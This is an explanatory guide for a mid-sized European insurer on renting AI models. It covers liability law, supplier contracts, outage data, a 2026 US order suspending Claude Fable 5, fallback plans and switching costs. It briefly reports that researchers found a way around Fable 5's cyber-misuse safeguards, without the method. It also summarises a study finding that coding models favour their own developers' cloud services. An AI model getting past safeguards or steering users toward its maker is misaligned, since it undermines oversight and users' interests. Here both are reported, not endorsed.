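White & Case notes that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work. The Omnibus also extended some relief for small firms, such as simpler documentation and lower penalties, to "small mid-caps". With 300 staff, the insurer is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise but might qualify as a small mid-cap, depending on its finances.

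### Who pays when a model causes harm

The AI Act is mostly meant to prevent harm and gives victims no general right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them a right to compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The victim doesn't have to show that the producer was careless. Courts can also order a producer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The maker of a defective component, which can include a model, may be liable alongside the maker of the finished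 product. A contract can't exclude this liability towards the victim.

The directive would still rarely help the insurer, because only people can claim under it, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A claimant whom the insurer underpays because of a bad summary has lost only money, so they would have to rely on the insurance policy and national law. If the insurer used a model to approve medical treatment and a wrong answer delayed an operation, the directive could well apply. The insurer might then be liable as a producer, because the directive also covers companies that develop a product for their own use.

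The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law decides most other cases. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains in detail how one legal system might handle harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this statement on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, and it would matter directly to an EU insurer only if English law governed its contract or the claim. But courts have decided few cases about AI harm anywhere.

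The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. Where no contract applies, a victim would usually have to prove negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses, because people can use the model for so many things. The application vendor and the firm that uses the product are more exposed to liability. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle" because they may have to compensate people further down the chain without being able to recover the money from the developer.

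An organisation can also be liable without being careless. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to keep patients safe, remain with the organisation even if it uses somebody else's tool. In the taskforce's example, a British hospital trust would have to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic system it had bought, and then seek a contribution from the developer. The more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. That is little help to the insurer, because its handlers make the final decisions.

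The taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they use AI without checking that it suits the task, put confidential information into an insecure system, or leave the output without human oversight. It also thinks a professional could sometimes be negligent for *not* using AI, for example a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system could have found. A claims handler who reads the whole file is unlikely to be negligent in this way.

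Proving what went wrong may be the hardest part, because a victim must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. That is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why a model produced its answer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, where several parties contributed to one harm, the taskforce would let courts ask only whether a party's mistake contributed materially to it. Courts may also draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records.

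This creates a problem for customers with zero data retention, because the supplier will have no copy of the request or the answer. The insurer should keep its own record of each summary, the instructions, the model version and any corrections the handler makes. Otherwise it could not show a court or its supplier what the model wrote.

### The contract, clause by clause

Suppliers revise their standard terms often, so the insurer should read the version in force on the day it signs and keep a copy. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business agreement are good examples of what to expect.

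Warranties are promises about quality. OpenAI promised that its service would broadly match its documentation, and Anthropic offered its service "as is". Neither promised correct answers. If a new version made more errors, the insurer would probably have no claim for breach of contract.

Liability caps limit what the supplier pays if it breaks the contract. Both companies limited most claims to the fees of the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. At $290 a month, the insurer's cap would be $3,480. If the supplier leaked one month's files, posting a letter to 20,000 claimants at $2 each would cost $40,000, more than eleven times the cap. A customer that switches to a model at half the price also halves its cap. However, the cap binds only the parties to the contract, so claimants could still sue the supplier directly under the GDPR.

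The most generous clause is the copyright indemnity, in which the supplier promises to defend the customer, and to pay any damages, if someone claims that the model's output infringes their copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI offered this to paying business customers, unless the customer's input caused the problem, the customer had altered the output, or the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing. Customers could also lose OpenAI's protection by switching off safety features. Microsoft required customers who built their own applications to use certain filters and keep test results. The clause is more valuable to an advertising agency than to the insurer, whose summaries mostly restate its own files and stay inside the company.

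Both developers gave customers whatever rights they had in the outputs. In many countries, a text without a human author may have no copyright, so there may be nothing to transfer. The insurer does not want to publish its summaries, so it can ignore this.

Customers should read the provider's use restrictions closely. OpenAI's 2025 usage policy forbade automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy listed claims processing as a high-risk use and required a qualified person to review results that went to consumers. A handler who reads the summary and the file before deciding would satisfy both policies, but a program that rejected claims automatically would not. Both companies also forbade customers from using outputs to develop competing models. If the insurer wants to train its own small model on Claude's summaries, it should first get written confirmation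 that this is allowed.

A service level is the share of time the provider promises the service will work. Large cloud platforms have typically promised 99.9% for hosted models, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the platform misses the target, the customer gets a credit, often starting at 10% of the month's bill, which would be $29 for the insurer. Customers on a developer's basic API plan often get no such promise.

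Anthropic's changes to its terms took effect 30 days after it posted them, or sooner if a new law required them. A customer who objects usually has no choice but to leave, and 30 days is barely enough time to test another model. Someone at the insurer should therefore read suppliers' notices as they arrive.

Suspension clauses let a supplier cut off access if it suspects a breach of its rules or a threat to its systems, sometimes before hearing the customer's side. Termination clauses can let a party end the contract even when no one is at fault. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could do this on 30 days' notice, and the customer could do so at any time. The insurer should also check what the contract says about returning and deleting its data.

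### What a small customer can negotiate

A customer that pays $290 a month can't expect a large supplier's lawyers to rewrite a contract for it. The cap, the warranties, the use policy and the division of data protection roles are effectively fixed. Kathryn Wynn, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned in comments reported by AIA, an accountants' association, that non-negotiable terms are unlikely to be accurate if they always make the customer the controller.

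The insurer can still choose among standard options. It can apply for zero data retention, pick a region, pin a version, sign the supplier's data-processing agreement and pay for a plan with a service level. EU financial rules require insurers to have certain clauses in these contracts, so it can also ask for the supplier's standard addendum for financial firms. Large suppliers have these addenda, though some may offer them only on larger plans. EU law gives some protection against terms that a customer had no chance to negotiate. Under the Data Act, for example, a supplier can't use such terms to exclude liability for gross negligence in meeting its data obligations.

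A claims-software vendor is more likely to bargain, since a firm of 300 people may be one of its larger customers. The insurer should concentrate on a few requests:

- a fixed liability cap, such as $500,000, for data breaches,
- notice before the vendor changes the model, with time to repeat the test,
- a current list of subcontractors, and
- a report of any breach within 48 hours, including breaches at subcontractors.

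The vendor would be taking on risks that it can't pass on to the model developer, so it may raise its price or refuse. If it agrees, its promise protects the insurer only up to the amount the vendor can pay, so the insurer should ask to see the vendor's liability insurance. The insurer can also buy its own cover. Clyde & Co note that firms can manage such risks with separate AI insurance or additions to existing policies. The insurer should check whether its current policy covers errors by a rented model.

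## Preparing for outages and withdrawn access

After an outage, the insurer may get back part of a month's bill under its contract, but it still needs the summaries. Short failures are common and mostly harmless for overnight work, because the software can try again an hour later. A model can also become unavailable for weeks if a government or supplier withdraws it, and then the insurer needs another model.

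### How often services fail

The largest public count of failures is based on users' complaints to Downdetector, a website run by Ookla where people report problems with online services. Ookla analysed 3.72 million American reports about four AI services and two cloud platforms, covering January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted the days when a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two.

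Much of this rise probably reflects Claude's growth. A service with more users gets more reports even if it fails no more often, and Claude's median was low because it had almost no reports in early 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) puts Claude's average for March 2026 at 2,830 reports a day. If its median for the whole period was below 283, an average day in March would have counted as a disruption. ChatGPT had many users from the start, so it took many more reports to pass its threshold. It still had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including one with about 68,000.

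Complaints also don't show which part of a service failed. An AWS outage on October 20, 2025 drew more than 315,000 American reports, and an outage like that can take down AI services that run on AWS. A connected product can also fail. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that a failure at Microsoft 365 had disrupted Claude's access to customers' mail and calendars for more than 24 hours.

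Suppliers' own uptime figures are more useful to the insurer because they list the API separately. Anthropic's status page showed API uptime of 99.17% for the 90 days to June 10, 2026, and the figure had risen to 99.46% by August 26. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on September 4. The last column of the table converts each percentage into hours for an average 730-hour month.

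| Service | 90 days to | Uptime | Downtime per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's API | June 10 | 99.17% | 6.1 hours |
| Claude's API | August 26 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| Claude's API | September 4 | 99.5% | 3.7 hours |
| Claude's chat website | September 4 | 99.4% | 4.4 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs | September 4 | 99.94% | 0.4 hours |
| ChatGPT | September 4 | 99.64% | 2.6 hours |

These availability figures are averages over many models and types of customer. OpenAI's *System status* warns that an individual customer's availability may differ, depending on its plan, model and features used. If the one model the insurer uses fails while the others keep working, the average may hardly change.

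Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), which is based on OpenAI's own notices, gives much worse figures. OpenAI had at least one incident open during 30% of the hours in October and 48% of those in the first 17 days of November. But the count includes incidents of any severity in any product, and one of the latest concerned billing for ChatGPT and advertising. The insurer's experience would probably be much closer to the uptime figures. It can check by logging its own failed requests, which would also let it detect failures without waiting for the suppliers' status pages. On at least one occasion, users were reporting failures on Downdetector before those pages mentioned them.

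Uptime figures also don't measure the quality of a service's answers, which was poor for some Claude customers in 2025. The insurer would have to check the summaries itself to detect such a problem.

Working at night doesn't avoid failures, because the European night overlaps with the American afternoon and evening. Anthropic's log for August 2026 includes an incident that began at 10 p.m. in central Europe and lasted just over four hours. Another ran from 6:50 to 9:36 a.m., when an insurer's staff would be starting work.

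### Three services down at once

On September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within an hour and a half of each other. The start times for the Claude and Grok outages come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The other times come from Notebookcheck and Ticong's (2026) *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. All times are in UTC, two hours behind central European summer time.

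| Service | Began | Ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |

Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Some users also complained about Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident, and CircleID found none in the history of Google's cloud service.

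Nobody has established a common cause. Claude and Grok are the most likely to have shared one, because Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI and the two services failed seven minutes apart. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to the companies that rent its machines, without naming them. Anthropic had not said whether the outage affected it.

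ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve Memphis. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, some users thought people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. Others blamed a cloud or network company, but AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

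The failures were also less complete than the headlines suggested. The Claude models that Notebookcheck lists in the long incident are all from the expensive Opus, Fable and Mythos families. The cheaper Sonnet 5 had a separate problem that lasted 19 minutes. OpenAI's incident involved 15 components of ChatGPT and four of its coding tool Codex, so customers who used only its API may not have noticed. The insurer almost certainly would not have noticed, because it sends its files at night and the trouble was over by early evening.

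### How much a second supplier helps

A service with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of a 730-hour month, or 3.65 hours. If a second service has the same availability and fails independently of the first, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the month, or about 66 seconds. Failures are independent when a failure of one service makes a failure of the other no more likely.

Two suppliers that rent machines from the same data centre don't meet that condition. If *u* is the share of time each service is down and *s* is the share of its downtime that comes from failures common to both, then:

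time both are down = (*s* × *u* + ((1 − *s*) × *u*)²) × 730 hours

If the two services share a fifth of their downtime, both are down together for about 44 minutes a month, 40 times as long as if their failures were independent. Even if they share only a twentieth, both are down together for 12 minutes a month. Shared failures cause almost all of this overlap, so a buyer gains more from a second supplier with different infrastructure than from one with slightly better uptime.

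No customer can observe *s* directly, and September 3 is a poor basis for estimating it because the overlap expected by chance depends on which failures are counted. Three independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, would all be down together for only about four seconds a year, so 93 minutes in one afternoon looks very unlikely to be chance. But incident records also include partial failures, which are much more common. Pingoru found that OpenAI had an incident open during 18% of the hours in September. If that were true of all three companies, chance alone would produce about 51 hours of overlap a year. The failures on September 3 were more serious than a typical billing fault but did not stop every request, so neither calculation fits them well.

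Service credits cover very little of the loss from an outage. The large cloud platforms have typically credited 10% of the month's fee if availability fell below 99.9%, and 25% if it fell below 99%. AWS customers could get the whole fee back only if availability fell below 95%, which means more than 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

If each summary saves a claims handler three minutes, a night without summaries would add 47.5 hours of work, worth about $1,710. If the service failed for ten hours that night, availability for the month would be 98.6% and the insurer would get back $72.50 of its $290. It would usually have to claim the money itself, and the contract normally allows no other compensation for downtime. Many agreements also exclude events outside the supplier's control, which could easily include a government order.

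### The export-control directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both models were unavailable three days later.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter ordered it to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

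The order was an export control, a rule that restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under such rules, letting a foreign employee in California use a model can count as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

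Customers who bought access through the resellers AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also lost Fable 5, and got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that companies might also be using the models indirectly, through sales software or coding tools. A program that automatically adopts the newest model could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone at the company choosing it. The firm advised customers to look for indirect uses like these and check whether any reseller was still sending requests to the suspended models.

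The government cited national security, and acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of leading models. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, and the government's letter to the company gave no specifics, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the concern justified the order.

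The two sides settled the matter within three weeks. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 would return worldwide on July 1, first on its own services. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that customers of the three cloud platforms regained access soon afterwards.

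Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that in exchange the company agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

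Anthropic restored the service with a stricter filter, which passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The company admitted that the filter would block more harmless coding requests than before. Some users also complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology, which would worry an insurer whose files describe injuries. A customer should therefore rerun its test set when a withdrawn model returns, even if the name and version are unchanged.

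Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. A service with 99.5% availability would take more than ten years to accumulate that much downtime. The damage was limited because few firms can have come to depend on it within three days of its release. A similar order against a model firms had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

The insurer would have lost nothing, since its task needs only a cheaper model. But the order's wording should still concern European firms. American customers lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic could have checked nationality perfectly, American firms would have regained the model but the insurer would not, because most of its 300 employees are foreign nationals under US law.

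### Other ways to lose access

A customer can also lose a model through a dispute between its supplier and a government. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Even a European insurer with no Pentagon contracts could lose the model if its software vendor works for the Pentagon and therefore replaces the model in its product.

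Suppliers sometimes cut off customers that compete with them. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Windsurf had some capacity through other sellers of Claude, but not enough for all its users, who had no contract with Anthropic. An insurer that gets its summaries through a claims-software vendor is in the same position as those users, so it should ask which models the vendor could switch to.

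Providers may also withdraw access because of where a customer is located or who owns it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. Chinese groups have bought European insurers, so an insurer could lose access to its model after a change of owner, even if it hadn't moved any data or broken any rules.

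Model developers can also lose access to their suppliers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, whose own models compete with Claude, also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing SpaceX's machines would probably cause shortages and slower service, not a complete shutdown.

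A supplier can remove a model from a subscription for commercial reasons. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reports that the company changed its mind in July and kept the model in its more expensive plans, while customers on cheaper plans had to pay for it with usage credits. Willison attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI. Suppliers can also suspend an individual account under their contracts.

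Scheduled retirement is the most predictable of these risks because every model version is eventually retired. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised at least 60 days for finished models and 30 for previews, and AWS promised at least six months on Bedrock. OpenAI gave customers three months to stop using a preview of GPT-4.5 through its API. Requests to a retired version normally fail, though some Azure customers had chosen a setting that automatically moved them to a newer version. That setting keeps requests working, but on a model the customer hasn't tested.

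Sixty days' notice is enough for the insurer, because comparing versions takes 39 hours of marking, which a few handlers could finish in two weeks. Someone has to read the notice, however, so the insurer should send suppliers' emails to a shared mailbox and put the retirement date in a calendar.

### A fallback plan for the insurer

The insurer should start by listing everything it uses a model for and deciding how long each use could stop. In *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, Cornelißen (2026) suggests separating work that stops during an outage from work that merely becomes unpleasant, and doesn't think three hours of downtime justify rebuilding a system. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies should have several models, fallback procedures and continuity plans. The insurer's list would show which uses can stop for a few hours, where Cornelißen's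 advice is right, and which need the analyst's precautions. The insurer has only the first kind of use today, but may well add the second.

| Use | Tolerable downtime | What replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly claims summaries | One working day | A second model, then reading the whole file |
| Drafting letters to claimants | Several days | Standard letters that staff adapt |
| A chatbot that takes accident reports | A few minutes | Automatic switch to a second model, with staff on the phone |

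The next step is to choose a fallback, which should come from a different developer and run on a different cloud. Anthropic sells its latest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A customer with accounts at two of these can survive a failure at one cloud, but would lose the model everywhere if another directive arrived. A customer who rents Claude and GPT from the same cloud could still use one if the other were withdrawn, but could lose both if that cloud failed. Even two developers with separate clouds may rent machines in the same building, and Notebookcheck points out that customers can hardly tell from outside. The insurer should ask both suppliers where their models run, though it may not get a full answer.

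If the insurer's main model is GPT-6.2 Sol on OpenAI's API, an open-weight model from a European host would be a better fallback than another American model of similar quality. It would protect the insurer against an American order as well as a technical failure, and nobody can recall parameters that other companies have already downloaded. It may be somewhat weaker than GPT-6.2 Sol, but summarising a claim is an easy task, so the insurer can put independence ahead of quality. Notebookcheck and Cornelißen both recommend a model on the customer's own hardware as the most dependable fallback, but the insurer would have to pay someone to maintain a machine that it might use a few nights a year.

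The fallback has to meet the same conditions as the main model before the first outage. The insurer needs a signed data-processing agreement, processing in the EU and zero data retention, none of which can be arranged at short notice. Greenberg Traurig warned Fable 5 customers to check their data rules and promises to clients before moving work to another model.

The insurer should then run the fallback on its test set, which would cost about $720 in marking. Models respond differently to the same wording, so the instructions may need changes, and the insurer should store tested instructions for each model. The fallback doesn't have to be as accurate as the main model. If it were right 88% of the time instead of 92%, it would make 38 more errors a night, at a cost of about $228. That is much better than losing $1,710 of handlers' time, as long as serious errors stay rare.

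Staff should be able to switch models without changing code. Cornelißen recommends keeping the model's address in a configuration file, which lets staff switch in minutes. A gateway can switch models automatically, but if it fails, the insurer loses access to both. For a single overnight task, a few lines of code in the insurer's own program are probably enough.

The program also has to distinguish between types of error. A message that the server is busy usually means that a later attempt will work. A message that the model does not exist, or that the account may not use it, means that waiting is pointless. A typical night could follow this schedule:

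| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | The program sends the day's 950 files to the main model. Without problems, it finishes in less than an hour. |
| After a temporary error | The program waits a minute and tries again, then doubles the wait each time, up to half an hour. |
| After a refusal of access | The program switches to the fallback immediately and alerts a member of staff. |
| Midnight | The program sends any remaining files to the fallback. |
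| 6 a.m. | The program lists the files that still have no summary. |
| 8 a.m. | Handlers read those files in full, starting with injuries and payment deadlines. |

By starting at 8 p.m., the insurer would have finished before the four-hour Claude incident in August began. If the incident had begun at 8, the program would have switched to the fallback at midnight and still had eight hours to spare. The program should save the model's name with each summary so the insurer can find and recheck the ones the fallback wrote.

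The manual procedure is simple, since handlers already read the file before they decide a claim. They would need about three minutes more per file. If 100 of the 300 staff handle claims, that adds just under half an hour to each handler's day. They could manage this for a day or two, but over the twelve working days that Fable 5 was unavailable, the extra time would cost about $20,500. If such a withdrawal happened once in ten years, a fallback that prevented the loss would be worth roughly $2,000 a year to the insurer. That is easily enough for an annual test of one fallback but leaves little for a third supplier.

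Finally, the insurer should rehearse for an outage. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can do the same task through the fallback without requesting new access, rewriting instructions or waiting for an engineer. The insurer could block its OpenAI key one evening without telling the handlers and see what problems they have the next morning. The test might reveal an expired key, an account limit too low for 950 files, or an alert that goes to someone who has left the company. On another day, the insurer should switch off both models and have the handlers work from the files alone. EU rules on digital resilience require most insurers to test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, so the insurer can include both exercises in that test.

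## Keeping the ability to change supplier

With a tested fallback, the insurer can get through a few bad weeks. To leave its supplier for good, it would also have to move or rebuild everything around the model. Its switching cost is the money and time this would take, plus any loss of quality. A planned move would take nine weeks and cost about $12,000, which is more than three years of its API bill.

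### Where switching costs come from

Instructions written for one model often work less well on another, so switching models means rewriting and retesting them. This takes a few days for a summariser but much longer for an agent, because a change in one step can disrupt all the later ones. An executive quoted in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that instructions for agents run to many pages.

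A customer that fine-tunes a closed model can't take the result to another supplier, because it contains the developer's secret parameters. The customer keeps only its training examples and has to pay to train another model if it switches. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that Ren Zhang, who heads AI products at PayPal, gave this as one reason the company now fine-tunes less. Customers that fine-tune an open-weight model can often download the result and move it to another host.

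Developers also sell software for building agents, and many companies rely on it. In an August 2026 survey, 110 of the 162 companies that named their main platform for agents chose one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Some of this software is easy to leave. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK is open source and can call other developers' models. Assistants that staff have built inside a supplier's product are harder to move. Costa lists more than 4,000 custom versions of ChatGPT at the drug company Moderna, which would have to rebuild each one it wanted to keep if it changed supplier.

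Document stores cause a similar problem. To make documents searchable by meaning, a model turns each passage into a list of numbers that other models can't use, so a new supplier's model has to process the whole archive again. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, reprocessing a year of the insurer's files would cost only $96.

Cloud companies may charge for moving data out, typically about 9 cents a gigabyte at list prices. If an average claims file with its scans takes up 5 megabytes, moving a year's files would cost $108. These fees matter mainly to firms with huge archives of images or video.

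Spending commitments can cost far more. A firm that commits to spending $1 million a year on a cloud platform but spends only $700,000 usually owes the other $300,000, so switching to a cheaper model elsewhere may save it nothing until the commitment ends. The insurer pays OpenAI for what it uses and has no spending commitment.

Every new supplier also needs its own security review, data-processing agreement and approval for zero data retention. These take about as long for a customer spending $290 a month as for one spending $29,000, so the burden is proportionally greater for small customers.

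The last obstacle to changing supplier grows slowly, as people who can do the work without the service leave. If 15% of the insurer's 100 claims handlers leave each year, after three years 39 will have been replaced by people who have never handled a claim there without a summary. The programmer who wrote the instructions may leave too, and then nobody will know why a particular sentence is in them.

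### Many suppliers, few replacements

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 81% of large companies use three or more model families, including models they are only testing. The 100 executives surveyed were not a random sample. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the survey and has invested in OpenAI, warns that they may come from companies more advanced in AI than most.

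Few companies drop a supplier, however. The 11% a year that Costa cites also appears in a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 16%. Another 23% of respondents had not changed models.

Both findings can be true because companies add suppliers for new tasks and keep the old ones. Companies in the 2025 Andreessen Horowitz survey used several models mainly because the models were good at different things, and secondly to avoid dependence. Costa gives the example of Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and originally used only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's after Google's Gemini did best at drafting in Harvey's own tests and an OpenAI model did best at pre-trial analysis. A company like this may find each of its three suppliers hard to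 replace for the task that supplier handles.

IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) supports this explanation. Of 1,000 executives in 16 countries, 73% described their AI as intentionally multi-vendor, yet 71% said changing their main supplier or model would be difficult. Organisations most often had several suppliers because business units made separate decisions or regions had different needs. IBM sells cloud and AI services and would benefit if customers worried more about dependence, but its figures fit the other surveys.

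Payment records suggest that leaving a supplier is easier for some firms. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes AI as a market with low switching costs and reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. But an earlier analysis, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. About 4% of customers cancelled each month at each company, which is evidence against a mass move from one to the other.

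A monthly rate of 4% is equivalent to 39% a year, far more than Menlo Ventures' 11%. But Ramp's figure includes businesses that cancel a few chat subscriptions, while Menlo Ventures asked people who build applications on the models. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has less obvious reason than the investors to favour one developer.

VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people at companies with at least 100 employees shows more clearly how much work it takes to change models. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within a year and kept the software around it. In that group, Marshall reports, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless. For 45%, performance dropped and the company had to rework its software, or it went back to the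 old model. The question covered any new model, including one from the same supplier, so the 47% doesn't contradict the 11%.

Some companies choose to stay with one supplier. Costa contrasts Morgan Stanley, which chose a deep partnership with OpenAI, with JPMorgan, whose data chief does not want to be "beholden to any one model provider". A company with a single supplier needs only one security review, and its staff can get to know one set of tools well. In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large firms preferred an established vendor's AI product where one existed, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. The insurer has fewer people to manage suppliers than these firms do, so one main supplier and one tested fallback are enough.

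### Coding models that favour their developer's services

A company can also become dependent on a supplier without anyone deciding it should. If the insurer's programmer has an AI coding assistant write the summarising program, the assistant may choose which services store the files and read the scans.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models favour services from their own developer or its close partners. They wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. Ten of the 13 models came from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls because their developers had no known link to the services in the test. None came from Anthropic. The measure was:

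bias = model's rate of choosing its own side's services − control models' rate of choosing the same services

A service that every model tends to choose doesn't count as evidence of bias. Across 15,600 short programs, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias. It was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9.

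The bias was stronger when models worked as agents and wrote projects of ten files. All seven linked models tested this way showed it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 39.2 points. Early choices also influenced later ones. When that model used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices for unrelated tasks in later files.

The services in each scenario were comparable but not equally popular or mature, and the control models only partly correct for this. The test covered only Python programs, and most of the models tested are no longer current. The test also doesn't show why the bias exists or what it would cost a company to undo. Still, the bias is large enough that programmers have reason to check for it.

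Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias, but supplying example code may work better. When Catal and colleagues gave three of the models a first file that used a particular company's service, the later files mostly used the same service. The insurer's programmer should therefore choose the services first and give the assistant a short piece of code that uses them.

### What a gateway can do

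PayPal's staff describe one of the largest gateways in Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. In September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and gave them access to over 100 models. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. An application sends the request in a format it already uses, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It identifies itself with an internal PayPal credential and never holds the supplier's key.

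2. A control service checks whether the user may use that model, obtains the credential for the supplier, and then checks whether the user has any budget left. If this service fails, the gateway rejects the request.

3. A filter translates the request into the supplier's format. For some uses, other software first blocks the request or disguises any personal data it finds.

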